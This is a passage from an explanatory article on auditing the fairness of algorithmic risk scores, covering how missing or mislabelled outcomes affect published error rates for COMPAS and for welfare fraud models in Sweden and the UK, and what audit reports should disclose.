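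An auditor with the code can score any person, real or invented, and see which features raise the score. The reporters found that the French models systematically targeted people in the most precarious situations. This finding is only about whom the models flagged, so it does not depend on who was inspected. However, it cannot show how many flagged people were innocent, or whether the models missed more violations in one group than another.

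### COMPAS and its missing defendants

ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, the risk score behind the dispute over predictive parity, had outcome data. The reporters compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had given those ratings to 72% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants.

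ProPublica's two-year file includes people only if they were arrested again within two years or spent at least two years outside a correctional facility. Defendants who stayed in custody without a new arrest are missing. They probably had higher scores than average, since a long criminal record raises the score and can keep someone in jail. If so, the inspection ratio is below 1 and the true false positive rates are higher than those published.

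The direction of ProPublica's finding does not depend much on the defendants missing from the file. Suppose that for every 100 defendants the file contains in each group, it omits five whom COMPAS had flagged and who would not have been arrested if released. Including them would raise the FPR to 50% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants, leaving almost the same gap. To close the gap, the file would have to omit about 24 such white defendants for every 100 white defendants it contains, and no such Black defendants. The size of the gap is less certain, because the number of missing people may differ between the groups.

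Coston and colleagues used COMPAS to test their method for comparing a model with equally accurate alternatives. COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any alternative of similar accuracy. This suggests that a model could have smaller disparities and be about as accurate, although the researchers had to judge accuracy from recorded outcomes.

### Rearrest and reoffending

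COMPAS is meant to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but arrest records show only whether police caught someone. A defendant with no new arrest may still have reoffended, in which case the recorded outcome is wrong rather than missing. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how much such errors could change the comparison between groups.

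Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter less.

In ProPublica's file, police arrested about 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants again. Fogliato and colleagues considered what would follow if the true reoffending rates were equal, which requires 12 hidden reoffenders among every 100 white defendants. The error rates then depend on how COMPAS had scored those 12 people. The table applies the researchers' formulas to ProPublica's counts:

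| Assumption about the 12 hidden reoffenders | FPR, white | TPR, white | Precision, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none (ProPublica's figures) | 23% | 52% | 59% |
| COMPAS flagged none of them | 29% | 40% | 59% |
| It flagged them as often as people without a new arrest | 23% | 46% | 67% |
| It flagged them as often as people with a new arrest | 16% | 52% | 77% |
| It flagged all of them | 5% | 63% | 94% |
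| *Black defendants, for comparison* | *45%* | *72%* | *63%* |

White defendants have a lower FPR and a lower TPR than Black defendants in every row. The white FPR rises only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the white TPR rises only if it flagged more than 52%. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the two gaps must be larger than ProPublica reported. If the flagged share was between 23% and 52%, which seems plausible, both gaps were larger.

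This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. In the table, large gaps in error rates remain even though the reoffending rates are equal. It also weakens Northpointe's defence that COMPAS had similar precision for both groups. If COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones, 77% of the white defendants it flagged reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants it flagged.

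The calculation assumes that police recorded all reoffending by Black defendants and arrested nobody wrongly. Fogliato and colleagues call these assumptions implausible but use them to simplify the explanation. They suggest treating the 12 people as the additional hidden reoffenders among white defendants relative to Black defendants, and they extend their results to cases where both groups have hidden reoffenders. Wrongful arrests would be a separate problem, because a person who was flagged and then wrongly arrested would count as a true positive.

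### What an audit report needs to state

Readers can interpret a published error rate only if they know which cases it describes and how those cases came to have outcomes. The audits in Britain, Sweden and Florida differ in how much of this they provide:

| Information needed | DWP, advances model | Lighthouse, Swedish model | ProPublica, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Requests the model scored | All applicants in 2017 | People with a two-year record |
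| How inspected cases were chosen | Flags and a random sample | Flags and a random sample | Stated, but effect not analysed |
| Inspection rates by group and flag | Not given | Approximate rates can be calculated | Not given |
| Correction and its assumptions | None by group | Random sample scaled up to all applicants | None |
| Range for each group's error rates | Not given | Significance tests only | None that allows for missing defendants |

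Inspection rates by group and flag would often be the easiest of these to add. An agency needs to publish only six numbers for each group: how many cases it flagged, how many it did not flag, and, for each of those two sets, how many inspections found something and how many found nothing. Outsiders could then calculate the error rates under the missing-at-random assumption, or bounds on those rates without it. The Swedish agency withheld even basic totals, saying they would help people cheat, but these six numbers would not reveal which features raise a person's score.

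A range should cover uncertainty about uninspected cases as well as chance error, but a significance test covers only chance error. DWP, for instance, reported that the difference in hit rates between UK and non-UK nationals was not statistically significant, but this result does not measure the fraud that the model missed in either group.

The statistical standards that DWP followed do not fill these gaps. DWP divided one group's rate by another's, a method that the UK's Cabinet Office recommends for comparing outcomes between ethnic groups. It then applied a "four-fifths rule", under which only ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 count as notable. As DWP describes them, these standards cover how to compare two rates, but not which rates to compare or whose outcomes to include. Under the same rule, the ratio of precision between women and men in Sweden (0.93) would not be notable, but the FPR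 ratio (over 1.7) would be.

Medicine has more specific guidance. Under the STARD guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests, last revised in 2015, researchers should report how many patients received the definitive examination and explain how they handled missing results.

In Britain, public information about fairness audits of benefit systems still depends largely on what the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) chooses to release. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal assessment became public only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it under freedom-of-information rules. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied in UK Parliament's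 *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no rates.

A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, this time to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Because the model is still on trial, DWP could decide now to review some unflagged claims at random and record each claim's chance of selection.
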